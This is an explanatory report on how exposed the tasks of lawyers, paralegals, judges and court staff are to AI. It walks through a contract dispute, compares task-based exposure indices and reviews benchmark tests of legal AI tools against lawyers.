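# AI and the legal profession: which tasks of lawyers, judges and clerks are most exposed to automation

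## The work of lawyers, judges and clerks, and what displacement means

The legal profession consists of the people who advise on the law, represent clients and decide cases, and the staff who support them in firms and courts. They spend much of their working day reading, searching and drafting, and large language models (AI systems trained on text that read and write in ordinary language) can now do a good deal of all three. It takes some knowledge of who does what to distinguish the question of which legal tasks a machine could take over from the question of whether lawyers, clerks and paralegals would lose work as a result.

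### A contract dispute, from first call to judgment

Suppose a refrigerator maker in Ohio buys compressors from a supplier in Texas. A tenth of them fail within a year, and the supplier refuses to pay for the $3 million in repairs. The refrigerator maker's in-house counsel, a lawyer who works only for that company, calls a law firm. A partner, one of the lawyers who own the firm, asks what the supplier promised and what went wrong, then gives a first opinion on whether to sue. The partner will be responsible for strategy and for dealing with the client until the case ends.

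An associate, a salaried lawyer usually in the first years of practice, does most of the early paperwork. The associate reads the purchase contract, searches for past decisions on similar warranties, and writes a memo on the weak points, such as a clause that caps what the supplier owes. A paralegal, a trained assistant who works under a lawyer's supervision, gathers the purchase orders, emails and test reports and puts them in order. The two jobs overlap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists legal research and drafting contracts among a paralegal's typical duties, and the Bureau's *Lawyers* also lists research and preparing documents. Advising the client and arguing in court remain the lawyer's job.

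The associate then drafts the complaint, which opens the lawsuit, and the partner revises it. A federal court can hear the case because the companies come from different states and the claim exceeds the $75,000 threshold given on the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts. The complaint goes to the court clerks. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a docket clerk records every filing in the case, and a courtroom deputy keeps the judge's calendar and arranges hearings with the lawyers. The supplier generally has 21 days to answer. The judge then meets both sides and sets a timetable.

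The next stage is discovery, in which each side has to give the other information about the case. The supplier may hold several hundred thousand emails that mention compressors. Document review means deciding which of them are relevant to the dispute and which the supplier may withhold as confidential advice from its lawyers. Firms give this work to junior associates, paralegals or temporary lawyers hired only for that purpose. Shannon Capone Kirk, who later ran the electronic discovery practice at the firm Ropes & Gray, started out doing document review in the late 1990s. In WGBH's *From Post-it Notes to Algorithms* (2017), Kirk recalled spending weeks in warehouses and conference rooms, going through boxes of paper and tagging the relevant pages with Post-it notes.

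Lawyers also question witnesses before trial. At a deposition, the partner might spend a day asking the supplier's chief engineer, who is under oath, when the company first knew of the fault. A court reporter transcribes every word.

Either side can now ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the parties have no real dispute about the facts and the law clearly favours one of them. The associates write long briefs for and against. In the judge's chambers, the first person to read them closely is often a law clerk, a lawyer who researches and drafts for the judge and is frequently just out of law school. A court clerk's job is very different. O*NET OnLine's *Judicial Law Clerks*, an official list of the occupation's tasks, includes reviewing motions to find the issues, researching the law, preparing memoranda with recommendations, and drafting or proofreading opinions.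 How much of the ruling the clerk writes depends on the judge, who still makes the decision and is responsible for it. The Federal Judicial Center's handbook tells new clerks that no two judges use them in quite the same way, and an article by Molloy cites research in which most appellate judges regarded doing all their own research and writing as a thing of the past.

The compressor case will probably end here or in a settlement, since the vast majority of federal civil cases finish before trial. Most of the labour in a lawsuit therefore goes into documents and negotiation, and little into trial. At trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the judge rules on which evidence the jury may hear, a deputy clerk logs witnesses and exhibits, and the court reporter keeps the record in case of an appeal. The jury decides whether the maker's account is more likely true than not, and a court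 clerk enters the judgment.

The sale of a company requires lawyers but no judge or court staff, and the lawyers on both sides want a signed deal, though on different terms. The buyer's associates and paralegals read the target's leases, loans, employment agreements and customer contracts, looking for problems such as an unsettled lawsuit or a lease that ends if the company changes hands. Lawyers call this due diligence. It resembles document review in a lawsuit, but instead of sorting documents by relevance, the readers pull particular terms out of each contract and report what they would cost the buyer. Other associates draft the purchase agreement, usually from the firm's earlier deals, and the partners negotiate the price of each risk.

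### Hourly billing and the pyramid

Law practices typically charge for labour by the hour, as UPCEA and Lightcast noted in *Jobs of the Future … and the Present* (2024), a briefing for universities on the legal job market. Hourly billing explains why a firm wants many associates for each partner. In an invented but plausible example, an associate bills 1,800 hours a year at $500, which brings in $900,000. Salary, office space and support cost the firm $500,000, and the remaining $400,000 goes to the partners. A partner with four such associates collects $1.6 million in addition to what they earn from their own billing.

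Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe law firms as pyramids in *From up or out to up and out*, an April 2026 essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Many juniors do high-volume work at lower margins, and the revenue supports a few partners whose work calls for more judgment. Associates who do not advance are expected to leave, hence "up or out". Roberts and Wilkins put contract review, due diligence and first-pass research at the base of the pyramid, and argue that AI is aimed at exactly that layer. Their argument rests on the structure of firms, not on measurement, but it explains why so much of the worry about AI in law concerns beginners.

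Hourly billing also gives firms mixed incentives to use AI. If software cuts a ten-hour research memo to four hours, the client saves $3,000 at the rate above and the firm loses $3,000, unless it raises its rates, charges a fixed fee or fills the six hours with other work. In-house departments do not face this conflict, because each memo they write with AI is one they do not have to buy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects clients to negotiate rates and scrutinise invoices more closely, which would push firms to pass on the savings.

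### How legal AI tools work

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a passage. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers towards values that would have made the prediction better. When a lawyer types in a question, the model builds its answer one fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far. Further training makes the answers more useful and accurate, but the basic procedure stays the same.

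This is why a model can fabricate a citation to a case or passage that does not exist. American case citations follow a rigid pattern of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on vast numbers of them can reproduce the pattern perfectly, but generating a citation does not involve looking up the case. For a famous decision, the most likely continuation is usually the real citation, because the training text repeats it so often. On a narrow point, such as how Ohio courts treat warranties on compressors, it may be a well-formed citation to a case that no court ever decided.

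Tool makers' main remedy is retrieval. The software first searches a database of real cases, then gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, so that the model doesn't answer from memory alone. The search often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Passages about similar things have similar lists even when they share few words, so a search for "defective compressor" can turn up a case about a faulty pump. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a research tool that the company Casetext built on OpenAI's GPT-4, using embeddings and summarisation to reduce the risk of wrong details about a case. Retrieval makes invented cases less likely, but the search can still miss the decisive case, and the model can still misread a real one.

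Newer models also work through a problem in steps before they answer. For the compressors, a model might check whether the contract contained a warranty, then whether the failures breached it, then whether the cap on liability holds, before reaching a conclusion. This approach suits law because legal tests often list conditions that must all be met. An agent can also carry out a series of actions using other software. It might search the database, open twenty cases, discard those that a higher court has overturned, draft the memo, check that every citation leads to a real decision and correct the ones that do not. An associate using a chatbot directs each of those steps, but may see only the finished memo when using an agent.

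### Exposure, automation, augmentation and displacement

Exposure is the extent to which AI could make a task much faster at equal quality. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it. They called the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters could apply it easily. They defined equal quality to mean that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. That standard is less reliable in law than in many trades, because a client may not discover a bad clause until the contract fails years later.

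An exposed task can be automated, meaning that AI does it alone, or augmented, meaning that a person does it with AI's help. The same model can serve for both. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sorts users' conversations into five types in its *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 reported that the share of one type, "directive" use, in which a person hands over a complete task, had risen from 27% to 39%. Anthropic reported that by January 2026 augmentation, where the user learns, iterates or asks for feedback, made up just over half of conversations in the Claude app, but automated use still dominated where businesses had built Claude into their own software. These figures cover all users, not lawyers in particular. They suggest that whether a task is automated depends a good deal on how an organisation sets up its work,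 as well as on what the model can do.

Displacement is a fall in the demand for human labour, in a task or a whole occupation, because a machine does the work. Automation does not always cause it. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) gave the example of bank tellers. Cash machines took over the handling of cash, which had been a central part of the job, but from 2000 the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2% a year. The machines had made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed tellers there for other work. The example shows that a job can outlast the automation of one of its main tasks, but Bessen was writing a decade ago, and it cannot show that a job will survive every later technology.

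Bessen found the same pattern among paralegals. Software for searching electronic documents took over some of their work and grew from the late 1990s into a billion-dollar business, yet the number of paralegals rose strongly. A 2014 article quoted in *Four Futures of Legal Automation* observed that lawyers, too, had prospered through computerised research, word processing and citation software, each of which somebody had expected to damage the profession. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, since the older tools found and formatted text but left most of the writing to lawyers.

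The outcome depends largely on demand. If AI halves the hours a typical contract dispute takes, firms must take on twice as many disputes to keep total hours the same. That could happen if lower prices brought in people and small businesses who now go without a lawyer. If clients only want the same number of disputes handled for less money, hours fall. Work can also move between occupations. Bessen notes that when publishing software let graphic designers lay out their own pages, typesetters lost jobs and designers gained them. Similarly, an associate with a good AI tool might take over a paralegal's drafting, or an in-house lawyer might take over an associate's research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to make paralegals more efficient and says this may reduce demand for them.

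### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence can show both that AI speeds up a task and that jobs are lost as a result. Ratings of tasks, by people or by models, give an informed guess at which parts of the compressor case AI could speed up. Tests of AI systems working alone show whether a model can write the associate's memo to an acceptable standard. For document review, researchers can give machines and people the same emails and count how many relevant ones each finds. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool, show whether the associate works faster or better with it.

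Prediction studies measure how well software forecasts the result of a case, which is part of what clients pay partners for when deciding whether to settle. In experiments on judging, researchers give a model a judge's task and test whether it rules as judges do and what influences its rulings. Surveys of courts and records of filings show how people use these tools under ordinary pressure, including the mistakes that reach a judge. Professional rules determine which tasks a licensed human must still perform or answer for, however capable the software. Only data on jobs, hiring and pay provide direct evidence about displacement, and they are hard to interpret because payroll figures don't show whether a firm hired fewer associates because of AI, high interest rates or a year with few mergers and acquisitions.

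## Estimates of exposure, task by task

Researchers who estimate exposure usually start from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which breaks each job into a list of short task statements. They score every task for whether AI could speed it up, then average the scores into one figure for the occupation. This takes less effort than observing lawyers at work, and it puts judges, paralegals and court reporters on a single scale. But the figures depend on who scores the tasks and by what rules, and a change of rules can reverse the ranking of legal jobs.

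### From task scores to a score for the job

Most recent estimates use the scale that Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose language model could by itself halve the time it takes. If the model alone would not be enough but software built on top of it would, the task gets a middle weight, normally 0.5. Everything else scores 0. The score for the occupation is a weighted average:

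exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × task score)

A lawyer who handles disputes like the one over the compressors might divide the working week among five tasks. The time shares below are hypothetical. The scores for writing briefs and presenting the case come from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), an exposure index from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The other three scores are guesses based on the index's scoring rules.

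| Task | Share of time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write briefs | 30% | 1 |
| Summarise published decisions | 15% | 1 |
| Search the firm's own case files | 25% | middle weight |
| Interview witnesses and negotiate in person | 20% | 0 |
| Present the case to judge and jury | 10% | 0 |

With the usual middle weight of 0.5, exposure is 0.30 + 0.15 + (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.575. Counting only the tasks that a model can speed up by itself sets the middle weight to 0 and lowers exposure to 0.45. Fully counting the tasks that also need software someone could build sets the weight to 1 and raises exposure to 0.70.

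Studies often call an occupation exposed when its score passes 0.5, so this lawyer is exposed under two of the three weights and unexposed under the other. Mouchel and colleagues found that changing the middle weight in the 2023 scores also changed the number of US workers in occupations above 0.5, from 5.5 million with a weight of 0 to 36.2 million with 0.5 and 74.1 million with 1. They argue that data can't show which weight is right, because the choice is about how much credit to give to software that nobody has built yet.

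The time shares are uncertain too. O*NET's survey data cover how often workers do a task, but not how many hours they spend on it. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. Mouchel and colleagues estimated time shares from the survey answers on frequency, and Anthropic used its Claude model to estimate them. If the five tasks above counted equally, the lawyer's score would be 0.50 instead of 0.575. O*NET also has a single entry for lawyers, so a trial lawyer who spends half the week in courtrooms and depositions gets the same score as one who drafts leases all day.

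With an exposure of 0.70, the lawyer would save 35% of the week, not 70%, if every exposed task took exactly half as long. The saving could be larger, since some tasks might shrink by much more than half. The score can also miss savings altogether. A tool that cut the time for each of the five tasks by 40% would save two days a week and leave the lawyer with an exposure of zero.

### Estimates made before ChatGPT, and one made just after

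The best-known early figures are for whole occupations rather than individual tasks. In *The Future of Employment*, first circulated in 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers would take over an occupation at 94% for paralegals and legal assistants and 3.5% for lawyers. They labelled a small set of occupations with the help of experts, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to the rest. A gap that wide is hard to believe, because the two jobs share a good deal of research and drafting. Software that could do nearly everything a paralegal does could also do a fair part of an associate's job.

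Frey and Osborne's scores are also a poor guide to exposure to language models. Eloundou and colleagues found that, after controlling for other measures, occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as easy to automate were slightly less exposed than the rest.

Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist, made a more careful estimate in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, first released in 2015. They used law firms' billing records to measure the hours lawyers billed for each category of work, then judged how far the technology of the day would reduce them. They concluded that lawyers' hours would fall by 13% if firms adopted all the technology at once, and expected a fall of about 2.5% a year over five years at a more realistic pace. Document review, the task that worried people most at the time, took up only about 4% of lawyers' hours at large firms, because the firms had already outsourced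 or automated much of it.

Remus and Levy's billing records are better data on how lawyers spend their time than any later estimate has used, and unfortunately the language-model studies have gone back to O*NET. The billing records, however, leave out judges, law clerks and any hours that a firm does not bill. Remus and Levy's assessments of the technology are also out of date. They expected computers to have little effect on legal writing, which ranks among lawyers' most exposed tasks in recent indices.

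In a March 2023 report, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI could automate 44% of tasks in legal work, the figure newspapers quoted most after ChatGPT's release. Only office and administrative support ranked higher, at 46%, and the average for all US work was 25%. The economists used O*NET, which rates how demanding each work activity is on a seven-point scale, and assumed that AI could handle anything up to level four. Their estimate therefore depends on the choice of level four, and they did not test a model on any legal task.

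### Two rankings from 2023 in opposite order

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) scores abilities instead of tasks. O*NET describes every job as a mixture of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. In an online survey for an earlier study, respondents had rated how closely each ability was related to each of ten uses of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling. Felten and colleagues used only the ratings for language modelling and averaged them for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that the job relies on most.

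Legal services ranked as the most exposed industry. Among occupations, judges ranked 17th, law clerks 35th, lawyers 50th, court clerks (grouped with municipal and licence clerks) 83rd, paralegals 85th and court reporters 206th.

The exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues rank four of these jobs in the reverse order: court reporters (0.96), paralegals (0.53), lawyers (0.432) and judges (0.405).

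Judges rank high on any measure of linguistic ability because nearly everything they do involves understanding or producing language. Telemarketers rank first, and the clergy rank 46th, just ahead of lawyers. Felten and colleagues based this ranking on abilities and did not ask whether a model could speed up any particular part of a judge's work. Eloundou and colleagues asked that question about individual tasks, and for a court reporter, whose main job is to turn speech into text, the answer was almost always yes. The task-based ranking is more useful for anyone worried about automation. The ability-based one mostly shows that legal work relies on language, and is not evidence that judges are easier to replace than paralegals. Felten and colleagues say they chose the word "exposure" to leave open whether AI would substitute for people or help them.

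The task-based scores also have a weakness, since no lawyers took part in an organised way. An early version of GPT-4 rated every task. The researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing model outputs rated the standard work activities that O*NET links to tasks, but only some of the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the human raters were "not occupationally diverse" and mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. On the three-level scale, people and GPT-4 agreed on about 66% of ratings. Raters tended to have trouble with activities such as negotiation, where several people would have to change their habits, and with decisions and counselling, where rules or custom call for human judgment. Much of what partners and judges do falls into one of these two groups.

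### The MIT index of November 2026

Mouchel and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and stricter instructions. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate all 18,796 task-occupation pairs in O*NET. The 2023 raters had imagined a worker with a chatbot, whereas the new instructions describe an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, and work in ordinary office software with the worker's permissions.

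For each task, a search system gave the models up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do. The models also received survey data on the occupation, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion. Each model split the task into two to five smaller steps and based its rating on the steps that take up most of the time, so an inspection does not count as exposed just because AI can write up the report in seconds. Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven sets of ratings, weighting each model so that the result matched recorded use of Claude as closely as possible.

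Average exposure across all occupations fell from 0.345 under the 2023 scores to 0.245. Exposure fell in 20 of the 22 broad occupational groups. In legal occupations it rose from 0.49 to 0.60, and business and finance was the only other group where it did not fall. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

Some tasks that GPT-4 put in the middle category in 2023 have since moved up or down. Preparing briefs and opinions, and filing appeals, now scores 1 for lawyers, as does reading pleadings and motions "to ascertain facts and issues" for judges. Presenting a case to a judge and jury has dropped to 0. The rise is partly due to progress in AI, since a general-purpose agent can now do work that once needed special software. The fall has more to do with the models' instructions to treat a task as unexposed if most of it depends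 on being physically present or dealing with people in real time. Paralegals work largely with documents, so their exposure rose almost to the maximum.

The same instructions probably explain why the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, since software did not get worse at transcribing speech between 2023 and 2026. Mouchel and colleagues say that the biggest downward revisions went to jobs with physical constraints or live interaction, and a court reporter works live in a courtroom. But 0.21 looks too low, because the instructions let the models assume a microphone, and a court could record a hearing and have software transcribe it afterwards. The old score may have been too high, since it did not account for the need for an accurate record that everyone in the room accepts, but it seems closer than the new one to what the technology can do.

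The legal scores also partly reflect the last step, the adjustment to match Claude use. Mouchel and colleagues found that this adjustment moved exposure towards better-paid occupations, because so many Claude users do knowledge work. They also publish a version without it, which they recommend to readers who want to know what AI can do rather than what people use it for. The adjustment also gave half of the total weight to one of the seven models, Qwen3, which had the lowest average ratings.

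### Anthropic's "observed exposure"

The scores so far describe what AI could speed up. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory that comes closer to measuring which tasks AI actually speeds up. A task counts towards their "observed exposure" only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it at 0.5 or 1 and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, with a minimum of 100 recorded uses.

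A task that passes both tests gets a weight of 0.5 if people only use Claude on it interactively, asking for suggestions and revising the answers. The weight is 1 if they always hand over the whole task, or if a business has built Claude into its own software to do it. Mixed use falls in between. The final step is the usual average over working time.

For the lawyer in the example, suppose Claude's records show plenty of use for briefs, 40% of it automated, and plenty for summarising decisions, all of it interactive. Briefs get a weight of 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7, and summaries get 0.5. If the records show too little use for the other three tasks to count, observed exposure is (0.30 × 0.7) + (0.15 × 0.5) = 0.285, about half of the theoretical 0.575.

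People often use AI for fewer tasks than it could in theory help with. Anthropic calculated that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, and found that Claude covered 33%. The study's only legal example is representing clients in court, which Anthropic considers beyond AI's reach. Mouchel and colleagues found that observed use in legal occupations as a group was below their estimate of 0.60, and use was also below their estimates in every other group. Anthropic suggests that use might lag behind capability because of legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time people spend on checking, among other reasons. These three reasons all apply to law firms.

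The low figures, however, could understate how much legal professionals use AI. Mouchel and colleagues single out this group because it relies on specialised legal services that Anthropic cannot observe. Interactive use also counts for half, so a lawyer who worked with Claude on every task, all day, would have an observed exposure of only 0.5. That weighting makes sense for a measure meant to warn of displacement, but it makes the measure a poor gauge of how much lawyers use AI, particularly in firms that require a person to check every draft.

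### How far to trust the scores

A model's rating of a task is only a judgment, and not a very stable one. In an earlier paper by the MIT team, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi had models rate tasks without supporting evidence. When they changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, more than 20% of the ratings changed. When the models had news articles, research abstracts and workplace data to draw on, fewer than 1.6% changed.

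Different models also disagree about exposure. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and co-authors that applied the original 2023 rules with three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and agreed most about purely physical and purely linguistic work. This gives more reason to rely on estimates for drafting and research than on estimates for a partner's work, which includes supervising associates and keeping clients' trust.

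Mouchel and colleagues also tested the scores against recorded use of Claude, looking only at tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed in 2023. When a task with recorded use was paired with one without, the task with recorded use had the higher 2023 score about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. With the MIT ratings, the figure was between 64% and 67%. That is a real improvement, but about a third of the pairs were still ranked wrongly, so the ratings are only a rough guide to any single task a lawyer does.

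Even that test is not fully independent. Anthropic counts a task only if it passed the 2023 rating, and the weights in the main version of the MIT index are fitted to Anthropic's data. If GPT-4 wrongly gave a legal task a 0 in 2023, the task has no observed exposure today, however many lawyers use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns for this reason that a hybrid of theoretical scores and platform records is not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. Agreement among these measures about law is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be. Economists still use the 2023 ratings to study jobs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses them to sort occupations by exposure in a study of unemployment and graduate hiring.

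A subtler difficulty for law is the time it takes to check a model's work. Eloundou and colleagues noted that the value of language models to lawyers depends on whether lawyers can trust the output without going back to the original documents. Suppose a brief takes ten hours to write without a model. If a model drafts it, an associate spends one hour on instructions and three hours verifying citations and quotations, for a total of four hours, and the task scores 1. If verification takes five hours instead, the total is six and the task scores 0, even though the draft is the same. None of these indices measured how long checking takes. That time presumably varies a good deal between a routine motion and an appeal on an unsettled point of law.

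Exposure estimates are even harder to interpret for a judge's reading of pleadings. Under the 2023 definition, whoever receives the work decides whether it is of equal quality. A brief has a recipient, but when a judge reads a motion, the only product is the judge's own understanding of the case, and it is unclear what it would mean for someone else to receive that. A summary might contain every fact and issue in the file and still leave the judge less able to spot a weak argument than an afternoon spent reading the file would.

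The score also does not show who may decide the case. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), criticises exposure measures in general for rating whether a task is technically feasible to automate while ignoring the economic, legal and ethical factors that determine whether anyone will automate it. For judges the legal factor is decisive, because the authority to rule belongs to the person who holds the office. A judge who gets through motions in half the time may be able to take on more cases or need fewer law clerks to prepare them.

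## Tests of AI systems working alone on legal tasks

Exposure scores are based on people's judgments of what a model could do. A more direct method is to give a model a legal task, let it work without a lawyer's help, and grade the result. Researchers and companies have done this with exam papers, research questions, contract reviews and a Supreme Court argument. Scores range from about 5% to about 95%. Much of that spread comes from how strictly the graders marked, and no lawyer has taken the tests on which AI scored lowest.

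### The bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that most American lawyers must pass to get a licence. The exam combines multiple-choice questions, essays and a performance test, in which candidates draft a document from a file of materials. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reports that GPT-4 scored 75%, against an average of 68%. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 50% and placed in the 10th percentile.

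In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) disputed the 90th-percentile ranking because it came from a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had already failed it the previous July. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays (Tech Brew, 2024). Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) quoted lower estimates from the same paper, the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 42nd on essays. The researchers who first scored the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute was only about rank, because GPT-4's score of 297 was a pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

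Passing the exam shows less about legal practice than the headlines suggested, because exam questions supply all the facts and a candidate can answer them from memorised general rules. The associate in the compressor case has to find out which state's law governs the contract and whether a recent decision has changed that law.

In a later experiment, AI models answered few legal research questions correctly from memory. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions. With search tools, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of them fully correctly. Without tools, it answered 8.7% fully correctly, and no other model did better.

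### Comparisons with lawyers

The evaluation company Vals AI published its first Legal AI Report in February 2025. Eight law firms, four of them anonymous, supplied more than 500 sample questions with ideal answers. Thomson Reuters (CoCounsel), vLex (Vincent AI), Harvey (Harvey Assistant) and Vecflow (Oliver) entered products. For comparison, an outsourcing firm hired "average" independent lawyers, who had two weeks to answer and did not know they were in a study. An AI model marked every answer against a checklist drawn from the law firms' ideal answers.

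| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting passages from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Building chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
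| Researching companies' regulatory filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The four-point gap on extraction is within the margin of error. The tools did well when they only had to copy out a single clause, but they tended to stop too soon when they had to find several. One question required every passage in a contract that disclaimed a warranty. Every tool found at least one of the three passages, but none found them all, an omission that could lose the refrigerator maker its case.

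Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* on legal research used better grading. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them, giving half the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the sources and 10% to presentation. Law firms again supplied the 200 questions. Lawyers from an American firm answered them and could use any research tool except generative AI. Those lawyers scored 69%, while ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored between 74% and 78%.

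The AI products outscored the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points. When the lawyers scored higher, their average lead was 9 points. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thought they had an advantage where an answer needed context, judgment or a comparison of several jurisdictions. ChatGPT matched the specialist products' accuracy of about 80% but cited weaker sources.

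These results probably overstate the AI systems' performance a little. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, and a short answer misses more items on a checklist even when a client would prefer it. Vals suggested this as a reason for the lawyers' lower scores. Companies could also withdraw before publication, and those that expected a bad score had a reason to. LexisNexis withdrew from the February report, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) noted that key vendors were absent from the October one and that at least one had taken part and then kept its results private. Vals does not sell legal AI, but at least one company in each report was its customer.

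OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) also compares models with professionals, in 44 occupations including law. Experienced people in each occupation wrote the tasks, and others compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. *ORQA* (2026), a separate test of professional knowledge, groups occupations into three bands by their GDPval results and places lawyers in the top band, where models win at least 50% of comparisons. But a win rate does not show how serious the models' failures are. A grader might reject one contract for its clumsy layout and another because it leaves out the cap on liability, and each would count as one loss.

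### Tests that give no partial credit

Legal Research Bench, the source of the results with and without search tools, is Vals's successor to its October 2025 report. Fifteen practising attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. A typical question has nine or ten required points, such as a particular statute or the right conclusion, and an answer passes only if it includes all of them and its citations lead to the authorities it names. Meeting every requirement is much harder than meeting most of them. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of nine points right, independently of the others, would get all nine right only 39% of the time.

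This explains how Claude Opus 4.8 could earn 85.4% of the available marks but pass only 42.9% of the questions. Drozdov and colleagues found that about 41% of failed answers lacked at least one item in the most heavily weighted class, which covers the central legal conclusion. Models did worst where they had to reconcile conflicting authorities, passing 20.4% of those questions compared with 29.9% of the rest.

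Newer models score higher. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard of 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.3% each. The leaderboard appears to use the 208 questions that Vals keeps as a test set. If so, Gemini got 116 fully right and the other three got 115 each. The best score was 80% in health law but 45.5% in family law, which had only 22 questions. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% overall, slightly below its older GPT-5.5.

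Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and cost about 59 cents per question. An associate who charges $500 an hour bills that much in about four seconds. Even a model that fails nearly half the time can therefore be worth using if a lawyer can check its answers quickly.

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, has built two tests that include law. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the older one, which covers four jobs, including associate at a large law firm. GPT-5 scored highest, with 67.0% across the four. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer test, which puts models in a simulated office. To build it, corporate lawyers and other professionals spent five to ten days acting out each project, producing emails, contracts and spreadsheets. They then wrote tasks that a model could complete only by using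 those files. Each of the 160 law tasks would take a lawyer an estimated 2.4 hours.

Gemini 3 Flash did best on the law tasks in January 2026, meeting every requirement 25.9% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 20.2% and GPT-5.2 at 18.9%. Those models are now old. The task writers had tried out drafts on leading models, which probably made the test harder for AI than a random sample of legal work. An AI model graded the results and agreed with human experts on 98.5% of individual requirements.

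APEX-Agents also shows that an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another, which matters because firms normally run an agent only once per task. Each model attempted every task eight times. Across law, banking and consulting, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once on 36.7% of tasks but all eight times on only 13.4%.

The hardest test of legal work so far comes from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that each task gives an agent an instruction and a client's file, and requires a finished piece of work for review. In one public example, a due diligence task, the agent looks for clauses that a change of owner would trigger and writes a report for the deal team.

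Two outside organisations run the test on Harvey's 120 private tasks, using AI models as graders. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led, meeting 96.3% of the individual requirements. It completed 27.1% of the tasks without a fault, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5.2. The top models met between 94% and 99% of requirements in nearly every practice area, from real estate to litigation, so no field of law stands out as beyond their abilities.

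When a test gives no partial credit, one faulty requirement on a checklist can cause a good answer to fail. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 requirements that no answer could have met and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Disagreement among graders also makes scores less reliable. When Vals had three attorneys mark the same answers in Legal Research Bench, pairs of attorneys agreed on individual requirements only about 83% of the time.

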